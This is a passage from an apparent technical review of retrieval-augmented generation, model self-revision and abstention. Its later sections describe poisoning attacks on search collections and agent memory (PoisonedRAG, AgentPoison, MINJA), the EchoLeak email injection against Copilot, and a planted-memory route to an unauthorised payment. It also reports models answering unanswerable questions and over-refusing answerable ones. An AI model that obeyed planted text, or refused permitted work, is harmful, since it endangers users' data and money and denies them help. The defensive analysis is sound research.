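Even with search, the model sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. One question asked for the home city of the Tennessee Volunteers football team's conference. The model correctly answered Birmingham, and a search confirmed that the Southeastern Conference has its headquarters there. The model then concluded that it had answered the wrong question and changed its answer to Knoxville, where the team plays. The last row of the F1 table gives the scores when an answer key is used to prevent such changes, and they are 4 to 5 points higher than CRITIC's.

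Gou and colleagues also reviewed a sample of CRITIC's HotpotQA answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. In 10% of them, CRITIC had changed a correct first answer. In 49%, people judged the answer acceptable, and it had been marked wrong because of a problem with the answer key or with how the scoring matched answers to it.

### Corrective RAG grades the passages

CRITIC checks an answer after the model has written it, whereas *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) checks the retrieved passages before the model writes anything. In Self-RAG, the model that writes the answer also grades the passages. Corrective RAG uses a separate grader, a version of T5 with 0.77 billion weights, so it works with a language model that has not been trained to grade.

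The grader reads the question with each of about ten passages and gives each pair a relevance score. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the range of scores as −1 to 1, with thresholds of 0.59 and −0.99 for PopQA. The scores lead to one of three actions:

- **Correct:** at least one passage scores above 0.59. The system keeps the passages and trims them.
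- **Incorrect:** every passage scores below −0.99. The system discards them all and searches the web, using keywords that ChatGPT writes from the question.
- **Ambiguous:** anything in between. The system uses both the trimmed passages and the web results.

For example, the system searches the web if the best of ten passages scores 0.3, but not if it scores 0.7, even if the other nine are useless. To trim a passage or web page, the system cuts it into strips of a few sentences, grades each strip, and joins the relevant ones in their original order.

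On PopQA, Corrective RAG raised accuracy over standard RAG from 52.8% to 59.8% with the version of Llama 2 trained for Self-RAG as the reader, and from 50.5% to 54.9% with ordinary Llama 2. Web access explains less than half of each gain, since standard RAG reached only 53.8% and 52.2% when Yan and colleagues gave it web results for every question.

Replacing bad passages doesn't explain much of the gain either. When the researchers removed the "incorrect" action, so that the system kept the bad passages alongside the web results, accuracy with Self-RAG's model fell by only 0.3 points, to 59.5%. When they instead removed the step that cuts irrelevant sentences, accuracy fell to 54.2%, hardly better than always adding web results. Most of the method's benefit on PopQA therefore seems to come from that step. Replacing passages may matter little partly because the threshold is very low, at −0.99,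 so the system discards the passages only when the grader is almost certain that all of them are useless.

The grader correctly judged the overall quality of the retrieved passages for 84.3% of PopQA questions, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt. But the grader was trained with relevance labels derived from PopQA, so it may do worse on other kinds of questions. A relevance score also doesn't show whether a passage is up to date. A page from 2020 naming Keen as Hertfordshire's fire chief would be highly relevant to the question, and Corrective RAG has no later step to check the answer.

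### When does revision do more good than harm?

Revision fixes some wrong answers and spoils some correct ones. If a is the share of first answers that are correct, c the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and m the share of correct answers that it spoils, then accuracy changes by

(1 − a) · c − a · m.

In CRITIC's GSM8K experiment, ChatGPT wrote a short Python program for each of the 1,319 problems, and a Python interpreter ran it and returned the result or an error message. The first programs were wrong on 363 problems. CRITIC fixed 117 of these (32.2%) but introduced errors into 41 of the 956 correct ones (4.3%), for a net gain of 76 problems, or 5.8 percentage points. If the first answers had been 95% correct and the two rates had stayed the same, revision would have lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, because correct answers would have far outnumbered errors.

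The gain also depends on whether the feedback reveals the mistake. In one GSM8K problem, a program calculated that 6.67 guests would make two party venues cost the same. The model flagged the fractional guest as unreasonable, corrected its equation and got the right answer, 10. CRITIC fixed 57.4% of programs with unreasonable results like this one, but only 26.7% of those with other reasoning faults, which ran without an error and gave a believable number. On SVAMP, another set of maths problems, an older OpenAI model lost 3.3 points even with the interpreter's feedback.

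In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the same two rates on factual questions as part of CorrectBench, a benchmark for self-correction methods. They compared two methods using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In CoVe, the model writes questions that test its answer and then answers them itself. RARR searches for evidence and edits the answer to match it. On HotpotQA, the two methods corrected nearly the same share of wrong answers (52.1% for CoVe and 51.3% for RARR), but CoVe changed 6.7% of correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 4.5% for RARR.

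This small difference matters because Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 88.3% of the HotpotQA questions correctly on its first attempt. At that level, CoVe's rates would raise accuracy by 0.2 points and RARR's by 2.0. If 95% of the first answers were correct, both methods would lower accuracy, unless a stronger model also spoiled fewer correct answers. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models in their tests, gained little from extra correction. They attribute this to the model already checking its work as it reasons, but having few errors to fix would have a similar effect.

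### Search doesn't always beat unaided revision

CorrectBench also compared average accuracy over several models, with about 100 questions per benchmark. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions. In Self-Refine, a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. RATT is another method that uses outside sources.

| Method | Uses outside tools | HotpotQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | no | 80.8 | 18.6 |
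| CoVe | no | 83.0 | 37.4 |
| Self-Refine | no | 85.5 | 40.7 |
| Reflexion, tools removed | no | 69.5 | 19.3 |
| Reflexion | yes | 88.0 | 26.9 |
| RARR | yes | 85.5 | 36.8 |
| RATT | yes | 79.6 | 25.9 |

Reflexion is the only method tested both with and without tools, and tools raised its HotpotQA score by 18.5 points. This gain probably overstates the value of tools, because Tie and colleagues note that Reflexion was designed to use them. Across the other methods, search had no consistent advantage. Self-Refine matched the search-based RARR on HotpotQA, and on GPQA the two best methods apart from RARR used no tools.

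The large GPQA gains may not contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that unaided revision doesn't help, because the first answers scored only 18.6%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among GPQA's usual four options. The first prompt or the grading may have been at fault, in which case revision could raise the score just by prompting the model to answer more fully or in the right format. This would be the same flaw as in the task with the 20 to 30 concepts.

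### Answers that are easy to check

By 2026, the blanket conclusion that unaided revision fails no longer held for newer models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) tested five models on tasks ranging from logic to word games, with no tools or answer keys. Revision raised the models' average score on every benchmark.

The largest gains were on logic formulas. Each formula joins several conditions, such as

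(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C),

and the model has to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. With many letters, finding such a combination is hard, but checking one is easy. If the model proposes that A is true and B and C are false, it can go through the conditions in turn and see that the second one fails. Making C true fixes it without breaking the others.

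Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 75.6% of the formulas at first and 93.6% after revision, and it never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. None of the five models did so on more than 2.1% of the formulas. This suggests that they were checking their answers, since a model that simply tried again would probably have gotten some formulas wrong that it had first solved.

Haiku's results were very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Revision corrected wrong answers on 11.0% of the questions but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 8.5%, so its score rose only from 11.0% to 13.5%. Haiku lost about three-quarters of the answers it first got right. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

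Stav and colleagues tested more directly whether revision helps more when answers are easier to check. They had two other models rate the ease of checking answers in each part of a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks. The gain from revision had a correlation of 0.65 with this rating and 0.54 with how much reasoning the tasks needed. The ratings are model judgements, and the experiment didn't compare revision with spending the same computation on several independent answers, a comparison that Huang and colleagues recommend.

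### Can models act on a correct report?

External feedback is useful only if the model responds to it properly. In September 2026, Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by giving the model perfect feedback. Each task set rules that a program could check, such as an exact length and certain phrases the text had to include. After every draft, the program listed all the remaining violations. If a draft was 12 words too long, for example, the program gave the current length, the target and the number of words to cut. The model could revise up to eight times.

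Average success for the 19 models ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.0%. Size didn't explain all of the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. The quality of the first draft didn't explain them all either. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B the same drafts to adjust to an exact length, Llama succeeded with 76.2% of them and Qwen3 14B with 17.1%.

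In 79% to 90% of failed attempts, depending on the type of rule, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. When Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier drafts and reports from the context window after a repeat, the next draft was more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. But final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, so most of the new drafts still failed.

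Small models can fail to correct their mistakes even after seeing the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer. Each model wrote a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then used the hint to retry the question. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Many hints were too general or contained faulty logic, and longer ones tended to help less.

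The strongest models evidently have little trouble following exact instructions about a text. But a search result doesn't list the errors in an answer, so the model has to work out whether the passage is about the same person, date and claim.

### Does a search make a fact checkable?

The results on logic formulas suggest why retrieval helps. A model can test an answer using the formula alone, but the claim that Darryl Keen is a fire chief contains nothing that could show it to be false. If the model checks the claim against its own weights, it relies on the same knowledge that produced the claim. A search makes checking a fact a little more like checking a formula, because it gives the model a separate text to compare with the claim.

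ChatGPT judged its HotpotQA answers better with search, and RARR spoiled correct answers less often. Both results support this explanation. A simpler explanation is that search just supplies facts the model lacks. This would account for most of CRITIC's gain on HotpotQA, where ReAct did nearly as well, but not for its gain on AmbigNQ, where ReAct's searches brought almost no improvement. Both effects are probably at work, but these experiments can't separate them because none varied how easy a fact was to check while keeping the available information the same.

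Finding a page that agrees with a claim is also a much weaker test than checking a formula, because the page can share the error. The Hertfordshire example nearly went wrong this way when the model searched for Keen's name, found a page about him, and judged it consistent with its outdated answer. If the model had stopped there, its answer would have stayed the same and the user would have had more reason to trust it. An older page that still called Keen the chief would have been even more misleading, because it would have had no retirement date to prompt another search.

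A query that includes the proposed answer makes this more likely, because both word matching and embeddings favour pages that mention the same name. An additional search that leaves out the answer helps, and so does looking for a more recent source when the fact can change. In the fire chief example, the query that found Woodman named the service and the post but not Keen.

A search can also fail to find the answer. CRITIC's first answer to one question was that Americans won 22 of the 23 track and field titles at the 1904 Olympics. Several searches found pages about the Games, including one with the total number of American medals, but none gave the number of track and field titles. The model withdrew its answer and replied that it didn't know. The answer key gave 21, so this reply scored zero on the benchmark, as the original answer would have.

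## What happens when the retrieved text is wrong, irrelevant or planted?

When a search fails to find the answer, models often give one anyway, as CRITIC's model did in the Olympics example. Passages that resemble the right one can also mislead them, as can false passages and planted text.

### Passages that don't contain the answer

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that explains the error and lists its common causes is highly relevant but insufficient. A sufficient passage only has to support a plausible answer, so it need not be true, and the story of the room is probably a legend.

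*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 115 difficult questions whose passages people had labelled as sufficient or insufficient. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
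| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |

Only 52 of the questions had insufficient passages, so each one accounts for about two percentage points. Still, all three models gave wrong answers when they should have declined to answer.

A model can judge whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to do this, agreed with human labels 93% of the time. But a system that declined whenever the passages were insufficient would lose some correct answers. On ordinary benchmarks, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even with insufficient passages. Some were yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the model supplied a missing fact from its weights.

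Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own estimate of its confidence. The system declines to answer when the combined score falls below a threshold, which the developer can set high for medical questions and lower for casual ones. Among the questions the system did answer, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. The sufficiency rating didn't always help, and it added nothing for Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue.

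Newer models still sometimes answer when they should decline. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the given passage can't answer. Frontier models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of these questions, and open-weight models without extra training answered 28.9% to 51.1%.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) used questions that physicians had written before seeing the report, so some reports didn't contain the answer. Claude Opus 5 answered 16.2% of these unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 15.6%. Across all 13 models, the rate ranged from 11.7% to 26.0%. A false answer could give a doctor a finding that isn't in the report.

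### Does searching make models less willing to decline?

Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when they had retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question in FreshQA, a set about changing facts, when it had no passages, and 18.6% when it had them. Most of that fall was justified, because the passages were sufficient to answer 77.4% of the questions. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. However, the 10.2% covers all the questions, and the 66.1% covers only those for which the search didn't find sufficient passages, which were probably harder.

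*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without search on a mix of answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly declined to answer less often, 47.7% of the time instead of 54.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost only about 2.5 points on average.

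Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, got the opposite result for a single search. They tested 27 models on the video game Minecraft, using wiki pages from March 2025 and questions about features added later. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the older pages describe only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that the item didn't exist and would therefore provide zero points.

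Models correctly declined 17.1% of unanswerable questions without retrieval, 56.4% after one search, and 46.4% when they could ask for up to two more rounds. Those extra rounds raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

The two results may differ because the questions differ. A model can recognise the false premise about tigers without any search, and retrieved text mainly gives it material for an answer. The model can't tell from the words "copper horse armor" that the item is too new, but it can see that copper is missing from a list of the four older versions.

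Both experiments suggest that models become less likely to decline to answer as they keep searching. In Xie and colleagues' tests, o4-mini correctly declined less often as its search limit rose from 0 to 19. Thakur and colleagues caution that their design can't separate the effect of more queries from that of more text. In their prompt, they also asked whether the passages were sufficient, but not whether the model should answer at all.

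### What it costs to make a model more cautious

Sinha and McDonald added one example of an unanswerable question to the prompt. Across the 13 models, this prevented a net 55 false answers, but it also removed 272 answers to questions that could be answered from the reports. Three-quarters of the removed answers had been mostly right. The example made the models decline to answer more often in general, but did not make them better at identifying bad answers.

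Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can also lead it to decline answerable ones. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. By contrast, when Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model on data in which 20% of the answers were "I don't know", it declined less often than before.

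Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested over 30 models in *RefusalBench* and found both answers to questions that should have been declined and refusals of answerable ones. GPT-4o declined in nearly all the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. The highest rate of declining for the right reason was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several.

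Asking other models seems more selective. Sinha and McDonald kept an answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also chosen to answer the question. This lowered the rate of false answers by 4 percentage points with no detectable loss in overall F1. However, running the other models multiplies the computation, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

Another option is to search again for whatever is missing. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. If a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds only the first two, a checking model detects the gap and the system searches for "rashes". The product answered 90.1% of a set of multi-hop questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four collections.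 These are Google's figures for its own product, and they don't measure how often it declines to answer when the answer isn't in any collection.

### Related passages that distract

A useless passage can do harm even when the right one is next to it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by giving a model a question q and a passage p without the answer. The prompt told the model to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't answer the question. They define the distracting effect as

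DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A passage's distracting effect is one minus the probability the model assigns to "NO-RESPONSE", so a probability of 0.2 means an effect of 0.8. One kind of distracting passage discusses a closely related fact, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question asks for Lincoln's.

Useless passages at the top of the search results distracted the language model more than those further down, and a reranker made the top ones even more distracting. Passages that the search system wrongly ranks as relevant evidently tend to mislead the model as well. Placing a highly distracting passage beside the right one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. Training on such passages raised accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with training on ordinary search results.

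Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied the number of distracting passages while keeping the input length fixed. Each input of up to 128,000 tokens contained one passage with the answer. The rest was "hard" distractors, which BM25 had found for the question but which lacked the answer, and filler such as random Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from zero to 10%, and much more slowly after that. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, 58% of the total loss in accuracy occurred between zero and 10%.

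Gao and colleagues explain this by how attention works. Each passage competes for a fixed total of attention, and a hard distractor gets far more of it than filler does. If p is the share of hard distractors and r is how many times as much attention one of them attracts as filler of the same length, the attention left for the right passage is approximately

A(p) = A(0) / (1 + p(r − 1)).

When r is 31, a 10% share of hard distractors cuts attention on the right passage to a quarter of its original level. A 50% share cuts it to a sixteenth, and a 100% share to a thirty-first. Filtering therefore restores little of the lost attention unless it removes almost all the hard distractors. If half the passages are hard distractors and a filter replaces four-fifths of them with filler, attention on the right passage rises only from a sixteenth to a quarter of its original level.

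In these experiments, filtering helped mainly by making the input shorter. Retrieving a few precise passages is therefore better than retrieving a long list and filtering it later. This fits the Corrective RAG results, where cutting irrelevant sentences mattered more than replacing bad passages. The main experiments used open models with 7 to 80 billion weights, so the size of the effect may differ in the strongest current models.

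### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

Retrieval is most useful when it overrides outdated knowledge in the model's weights, but this is also its greatest danger, because a false passage can override correct knowledge in the same way.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this conflict on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. The researchers altered the answers in the retrieved passages, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. When a model's own answer was right, it still adopted the passage's false one more than 60% of the time. Models rarely rejected a correct passage in favour of their own wrong answer.

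No fixed level of trust can prevent both mistakes. Suppose that either the passage or the model's own answer is right. Let c be the share of conflicts in which the passage is right, and f the share in which the model follows it. If the model follows passages without regard to whether they are right, its accuracy is

f · c + (1 − f)(1 − c).

Suppose a retrieved passage contradicts the model's memory and exactly one of them is right. Let c be the probability that the passage is right, and f the fraction of the time the model follows it. For news after the knowledge cutoff, c might be 0.95, so a model that always follows the passage is right 95% of the time, and one that always ignores it is right 5% of the time. In a collection that someone has tampered with, c might be 0.1, and those accuracies become 10% and 90%. Following the passage half the time (f = 0.5) gives 50% in both cases. To do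 better in both, the model needs some sign of which passages to trust.

In *ClashEval*, models were more likely to adopt a retrieved passage's answer when they had been unsure of their own, and less likely when the passage's figure was far from theirs. This protects against absurd errors but not plausible ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models a genuine passage with the right answer replaced by a believable false one, along with four passages that contained no answer. Prompts telling the models to decline when the evidence was misleading failed in this condition.

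Rerankers don't reliably filter out such passages either. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) mixed conflicting, adversarial and negated passages with real search results, and the reranker placed many of the added passages near the top. A negated passage can share almost every word with the true one, so scoring by relevance is unlikely to exclude it.

Labeling each passage with its source and date helps. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested recent models on facts that had changed. The models handled outdated documents fairly well, but their accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points when the researchers hid the sources' web addresses. They relied heavily on dates and sources and much less on the documents' content. Models could therefore trust a false page that has a recent date and a respectable-looking address. They selected evidence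 much better when prompted to judge each document explicitly, though this added a step to every search.

### Planted text in a searched collection

An attacker can tailor a false passage so that a search will find it. In *PoisonedRAG*, from 2024, Zou, Geng and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add text to the collection, as anyone can with a public wiki, but couldn't change the model or the search system. When they planted five texts for each targeted question in a collection of millions, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

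*AgentPoison*, from the same year, targeted agents' memories and knowledge bases. The attacker had to be able to write to the store and get a particular phrase into the user's request. Attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although the planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%, so routine testing would probably not reveal the attack.

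In *MINJA*, from 2025, the attacker was an ordinary user who could only send requests to an agent that kept one memory for all its users. On average, more than 95% of the attempts left a harmful record in memory, and more than 70% of the later attacks on other users' requests succeeded. All three experiments used models that are now old, and the researchers chose the targets, so these rates don't show how likely an attack on a current product is to succeed.

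Attacks of this kind have also appeared outside research papers. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an email that Copilot might later retrieve while answering an employee's question, and text in the email could make Copilot leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it hadn't affected any customers. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were attaching hidden instructions to links on their websites for AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. They found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

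Comparing sources offers some protection, but only if the sources are independent. A search that returns five passages could return all five planted texts from the *PoisonedRAG* experiment, and they would agree with one another. An agent should therefore give little weight to how many passages support a claim and more to how many separate publishers do. This requires reliable records of who published each passage.

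### Why a planted memory is worse than a planted page

A planted web page affects an agent only when a search returns it, and its publisher or the search engine can remove it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues point out in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that a planted memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Suppose an agent reads a malicious document on Monday and saves a note that the user has approved a certain supplier. On Friday the user asks it to pay an invoice. That request is harmless, so a filter that checks only the user's requests would not detect the attack.

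A note that an agent saves from a document looks like something the agent established itself. Generative Agents, for example, stores an agent's observations and conclusions in one list. If a later summary omits the note's source, the agent can no longer tell an outsider's claim from the user's decision.

Models can give extra weight to text that appears to be their own. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), some conversations included an earlier reply in which the assistant had confidently stated an answer. When the evidence was neutral, this reply made Gemma decline 31.9 percentage points less often and gpt-oss 6.7 points less often. When an insistent user made the claim instead, gpt-oss declined 41.3 points more often. The user's claim was also worded differently, so the speaker may not explain the whole difference. The experiment didn't use stored memories, but models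 could give a planted memory the same extra weight.

### Limiting, tracing and undoing what an agent writes

The simplest defence is to restrict what can enter memory, as Codex and Anthropic's memory tool let developers do. Giving each user a separate store would remove the shared memory that *MINJA* depended on. But restrictions can also keep out useful information. For example, an agent that never saves anything from the web must look up the same documentation every time.

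Provenance, information about where a stored item came from and when, allows finer control over how an agent uses that item. An agent could use a note from an unknown website as background but refuse to treat it as permission to spend money. Ding and colleagues similarly distinguish a record's content from its authority to influence the agent's actions. For instance, a saved preference can silently set a tool's default options even if the user never meant it to.

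Provenance is easy to lose when a system merges or summarises its records. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that provenance also takes more work to maintain as the store grows.

People can also review memories before the agent uses them, as Anthropic's dreaming process allows. But a planted note can look as sensible as AppWorld's answer rule, and few people will read hundreds of entries closely.

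When a bad record gets through, the developer has to undo its effects. In the supplier example, the agent might write a lesson on Wednesday based on Monday's note, and a nightly process might merge both into a summary. Deleting the original note leaves the lesson and the summary in place. Restoring Sunday's copy of the store removes all three, along with every legitimate memory saved since then. If each record lists the records it came from, the developer can find and remove just the affected ones. Neither method recovers a payment the agent has already made, so the developer also needs a log that connects the agent's actions to the memories that led to them.

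Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that research focuses much more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or repairing it. They call rollback the rarest capability, and its benefits are therefore uncertain. A developer who needs it should test it by planting a harmless false record, rolling it back, and checking whether every trace disappears.

### Deleting personal data

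Deleting information at a user's request raises the same difficulty. Suppose the user who moved to San Francisco asks her assistant to forget her old New York address. Removing one entry may leave copies in the original chat, a summary, a reflection about her neighbourhood, the search index or an earlier copy of the store. If several users share the store, her address could also appear in someone else's session.

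A developer can at least check a deletion from an external store by searching for remaining copies, which isn't possible with a model's weights. Deletion conflicts with rollback, though. Backups let a developer recover from a planted memory, but they also preserve the address the user asked the system to forget, and restoring one would bring it back. The system therefore has to delete the address from the backups too, or keep a list of deletions and reapply it after every restoration.
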